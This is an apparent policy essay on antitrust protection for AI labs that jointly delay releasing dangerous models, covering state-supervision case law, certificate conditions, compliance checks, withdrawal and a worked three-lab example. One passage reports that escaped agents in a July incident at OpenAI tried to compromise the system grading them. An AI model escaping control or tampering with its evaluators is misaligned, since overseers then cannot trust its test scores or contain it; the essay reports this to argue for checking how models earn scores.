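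Agreements between title insurers, which protect property buyers against defects in ownership, raised the question of how much state supervision is enough. Several of the largest insurers agreed on fees for searching property records and filed them with state officials. The fees took effect unless the state rejected them within a set time, such as 30 days. Wisconsin asked for evidence to support a 1971 increase and received it in 1978. Montana let a 1983 filing take effect at once and asked for more profit data, which the insurers apparently never sent. A Connecticut official who did examine a 20 percent increase said he had no authority to question expenses he thought quite high.

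In *FTC v. Ticor Title Ins. Co.* (1992), the Supreme Court held that the "mere potential for state supervision" does not replace an actual state decision, and that a scheme counts as the state's own only if officials have worked out its specifics. A lower court had found the supervision sufficient because the states had staff, money and legal power to regulate. The Supreme Court left room for officials to check by sampling and for an occasional lapse. Wisconsin and Montana, whose systems were in dispute, joined 34 other states in arguing against broad immunity. By then the insurers had abandoned their joint rate-setting because of private treble-damages suits, which immunity would have blocked.

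A supervisor must also be independent of the market. Six of the eight members of North Carolina's dental board were practicing dentists. After dentists complained that other businesses were whitening teeth for less, the board sent at least 47 letters ordering them to stop. In *North Carolina Bd. of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), the Supreme Court denied the board immunity. It said that a supervisor must always review the substance of the restraint, have the power to veto or change it, actually decide, and not be an active competitor in the market.

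The FTC (2015) then published staff guidance on supervising such boards. Its staff check whether the supervising officials gathered the necessary information, judged the merits and gave written reasons, according to JD Supra's *FTC Provides Guidance on State Regulatory Board Antitrust Liability*.

The notice procedure in the July 2026 AI bill would fail this standard because nobody has to make a decision. Many shipping agreements would also fail it, although the Federal Maritime Commission monitors them. A certificate signed by both Commerce and the Antitrust Division would meet the standard when issued, but to keep meeting it, the agencies would also have to supervise what the labs do afterwards.

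The standard does not guard against political pressure, because the White House does not compete with AI developers. According to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026), CAISI officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. Requiring officials to publish written reasons would at least make it harder to hide a decision that contradicted the technical findings.

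### Seven conditions

| Condition | Abuse it prevents |
|---|---|
| A named hazard and an end point | A delay that outlasts the danger |
| Open membership | Leading labs keeping test results and safety methods from smaller rivals |
| No exchange of prices or product plans | Coordinating sales during safety talks |
| A lawyer or official at every meeting | Private bargaining that nobody outside the labs hears |
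| Records of what members discussed and shared | Later disputes that depend on memory |
| Notice of changes | Carrying out a different agreement from the one officials approved |
| Separate teams for shared data | Product staff learning from a rival's test results |

A capability checkpoint of the kind Amodei proposed has no date, and each lab largely controls how quickly it finishes its own safety tests. If the slowest lab is also furthest behind in the market, it gains by finishing late. A certificate should therefore set a final date for the delay and a technical result that would end it sooner.

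Open membership in an agreement protects small developers, but it can harm customers. Suppose three labs with 70 percent of the market delay a product, and a fourth with 20 percent stays out. Customers can switch to the fourth lab, but if it joins, the delay covers 90 percent of the market and customers have few alternatives. Any developer should be able to obtain the safety findings on equal terms, subject to a security check, but officials should approve each new participant in the delay. Members should also have to promise not to penalize outsiders, for example by asking a cloud provider to refuse them computing power.

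Labs cannot arrange a delay without some discussion of product plans, and Mondaq notes that the agencies' 2014 statement on cyber threats does not necessarily settle questions about release timing. An official could collect each lab's planned release dates and tell the others only whether a model falls under the agreement. The labs would then learn that a rival has a dangerous model, but not when the rival had planned to release it.

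**Meetings.** The chlorine exporters' certificate of 1985 relied on a lawyer to attend discussions and keep records. That may be enough for technical talks about test methods. But a lawyer paid by the labs would have to object to their own client's conduct, so a federal employee should attend any meeting about limits on training or release, as Section 708 requires for meetings under its agreements.

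**Separate teams.** The AI bill requires "reasonable internal controls". A certificate could define these by naming the people who may see another lab's data and barring them from work on prices, product design and release schedules until the data is out of date. This is harder for a small developer, where the same few people may do all these jobs. A small developer could instead send its data to an outside tester and receive only the combined results.

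The bill contains few of the other conditions. Senator Adam Schiff's office presented it in July mainly as a way to fight distillation attacks by foreign adversaries and to share information about threats, which may explain why its rules on joint delays are so limited.

### Checking compliance, and what each check misses

**Reports on training runs** suit an agreement that limits the size of new models. Officials can compare a lab's report with the number of chips the lab owns or rents. A lab whose chips perform 10²⁰ operations a second can complete a run of 10²⁶ operations, the FRONTIER Act's threshold, in 10⁶ seconds, or less than 12 days. With monthly reports, officials might not hear of a forbidden run until it was over. The lab should therefore report each run before starting it.

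A lab could also split the computing for one model into successive runs that each stay below the threshold. For example, three runs of 4 × 10²⁵ operations add up to 1.2 × 10²⁶. Counting all the computing spent on a model would prevent this, but it would miss improvements from better tools around the model or from AI systems that help design the next one. The revised FRONTIER Act would add audits and disclosure for the second kind of improvement, according to Lau and colleagues.

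Evaluators inside the labs could see internal models and learn of incidents and changes of plan as they happen. Amodei proposed giving them "desks in our offices, access badges, and company laptops", and compared them to the federal supervisors who work inside large banks. An important difference is that bank supervisors work for the government.

Townhall's *Against AI Regulatory Capture* (2026) quotes David Sacks, President Trump's former AI czar, as writing that METR is "intertwined with Anthropic's investors and staff". The column makes a similar argument based on the funding of AI safety groups. Shared donors would give any rival a reason to distrust METR's findings, though they do not prove that METR has softened one. This is another reason for the government to choose the evaluators itself.

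An evaluator at a desk will not hear phone calls between executives of two labs. The systems under test can also interfere with the results. According to Holland & Knight, the escaped agents in the July incident at OpenAI tried to compromise the system that was grading them. If an agreement depends on a test score, someone has to check how the model got that score.

**Audits** check records after the fact. The White House accord of September asks each company to accept an external auditor, but AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage* points out that the 308-word accord names no auditors and sets no consequences for noncompliance. Even a well-designed audit can miss violations if it covers only a sample of the records. Suppose the labs hold 50 meetings and discuss prices at three of them. An auditor who reads the records of ten meetings chosen at random has about a 50 percent chance of missing all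 three. Reading 25 cuts that chance to about 12 percent. Even reading all 50 would not reveal the price discussions if the labs left them out of the minutes.

**Whistleblower channels** can reveal unrecorded conversations. Employees may hesitate to report if they own shares in the company or fear for their careers, and those who speak publicly can expect scrutiny. When Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives", Townhall's reply mentioned who had paid for his scholarship in 2022. A confidential channel to the Antitrust Division would let officials check an allegation before the person who made it became the subject of public debate. It would still miss breaches known only to people who profit from them, and some reports will be mistaken.

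All four methods work better if officials can demand documents. AI Central reports that the FTC is investigating how AI companies disclose and contain incidents, and plans to compel testimony from executives at OpenAI and Anthropic and from METR. Congress should let officials use such powers against certificate holders, rather than copy the export law, which bars the Justice Department from making its usual demands.

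### How officials would withdraw a certificate

One contributor to the U.S. Chamber of Commerce panel preferred guidance to a statutory exemption partly because agencies can more easily amend or withdraw outdated guidance. Certificates have some of that advantage, since officials can end one without asking Congress to change the law. Protection under the AI bill applies without anyone granting it, so there is no grant to withdraw.

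Withdrawal should treat a lab that broke the rules differently from one that simply no longer needs protection.

| Trigger | Protection for earlier conduct | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| The hazard has passed | All labs keep it | The delay ends within days |
| An outsider releases an equally capable model | All labs keep it | The delay ends unless it still reduces the risk |
| Customers suffer more harm than officials expected | All labs keep it | Officials shorten or end the delay |
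| A lab breaks a condition | The breach itself has none | Exchanges of information stop at once |
| A lab lied in its application | That lab loses it from the start | Officials review the finding that relied on the lie |

Voiding the whole certificate for fraud, as the export program does, would be too harsh for a joint delay if only one lab had lied. Customers could then collect the whole treble judgment from an honest lab that had relied on the certificate. Only the labs that lied, or knew about the lie, should lose protection for past conduct.

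**Notice and hearing.** Commerce would send the labs a letter with the facts and the proposed action, and the labs could reply. The export program's process takes at least 60 days, so if Commerce followed that timetable, a letter sent on the first day of a 60-day delay would change nothing before the delay ended. Allowing seven days for written replies, then holding a hearing where customers could also speak, would be short but workable. Officials could discuss classified evidence in a closed part of the hearing.

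**Emergency suspension.** Officials should be able to stop the labs' exchanges of commercial information the same day, because stopping them does not make any model more dangerous. During a suspension, the labs should continue to report attacks in progress through an official.

Suddenly ending the delay itself is riskier. Each lab would know that its rivals could release, and would want to be first. A lab that kept waiting would also worry that a plaintiff might treat its silence as proof that the agreement had continued. If software makers need 40 days to repair the flaws that the models can exploit, and officials end the delay on day 25, the labs might release their models 15 days before the repairs are finished.

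Briefly continuing the protection until the repairs are finished, but never past the certificate's original end date, would remove that gap. During that time, the labs would make no new promises and would stop discussing releases. If Congress passes something like the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could instead order each lab to wait, provided the danger met the act's high threshold. If officials withdraw the certificate because they find that the hazard never existed, the delay should end immediately, since customers would gain nothing from continuing it.

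**Court review.** Labs and injured customers should both be able to challenge a decision in a federal appeals court. One such court overturned the Transportation Department's withdrawal of Delta and Aeroméxico's immunity because the department had not explained its change of method. An AI certificate should therefore record the facts behind the approval, including the members' market shares and the expected repair time, so that officials could later point to what had changed. Courts are too slow to supervise a short delay day by day. The airlines waited 58 days after the withdrawal order for the court to suspend it. Review would mostly decide which labs kept protection for what they had already done.

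### A certificate for the three labs

The three labs that found their models could break into company networks wanted to hold back releases from June 1 to July 31. Suppose they apply on June 1 and agree to do nothing jointly until officials answer, and each decides on its own to hold back its model in the meantime. Commerce issues a certificate on June 15, with a written safety finding from CAISI and the Antitrust Division's signed consent. Its terms are as follows.

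1. The delay covers only models that solve at least half of a 400-task hacking test, which CAISI runs.
2. It ends on July 31, or as soon as CAISI finds that software makers have repaired the listed flaws. An extension needs a new application.
3. The labs stay free to train models, release models below the threshold and set their own prices. They may not pressure customers or suppliers to avoid outsiders.
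4. Another developer may join on the same terms if both departments approve.
5. Release dates go only to a designated official. The labs may not exchange prices, customer lists or product plans.
6. A federal employee attends every meeting, and the labs send minutes and copies of shared files to both departments within two days.
7. Flaw reports go to a named team in each lab, whose members may not work on pricing, product design or release schedules for six months.
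8. The labs report any change to the agreement before carrying it out, and any release or breach within 24 hours.
9. A government-chosen evaluator has access to each lab, and employees can report breaches confidentially to the Antitrust Division.

On June 30 an employee of the first lab tells the Division that the lab's sales director has been trading launch dates for autumn products with the second lab since June 22. The minutes contain nothing about this, and the evaluators had no reason to look at the sales director's messages. Officials obtain the messages the next day and confirm the report. Commerce immediately suspends the labs' exchanges, keeps the delay in force and sends all three labs a letter. The labs reply by July 8, and officials hold a hearing on July 9.

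On July 10 Commerce withdraws the certificate because it no longer trusts the first two labs to keep commercial bargaining out of the agreement. CAISI expects the repairs to take until July 20, so protection for the delay continues until then. Commerce publishes its reasons but leaves out the technical details of the flaws. After July 20 each lab decides alone when to release.

The third lab keeps its protection for the whole period. The first two remain protected for the delay, because removing that protection on July 10 would have given them a reason to release immediately. The certificate never covered their messages, so customers can sue them for treble damages if exchanging those messages raised prices or held back the autumn products. The first lab could ask an appeals court to restore the certificate, but it would regain at most the 11 days of protection between July 20 and July 31.
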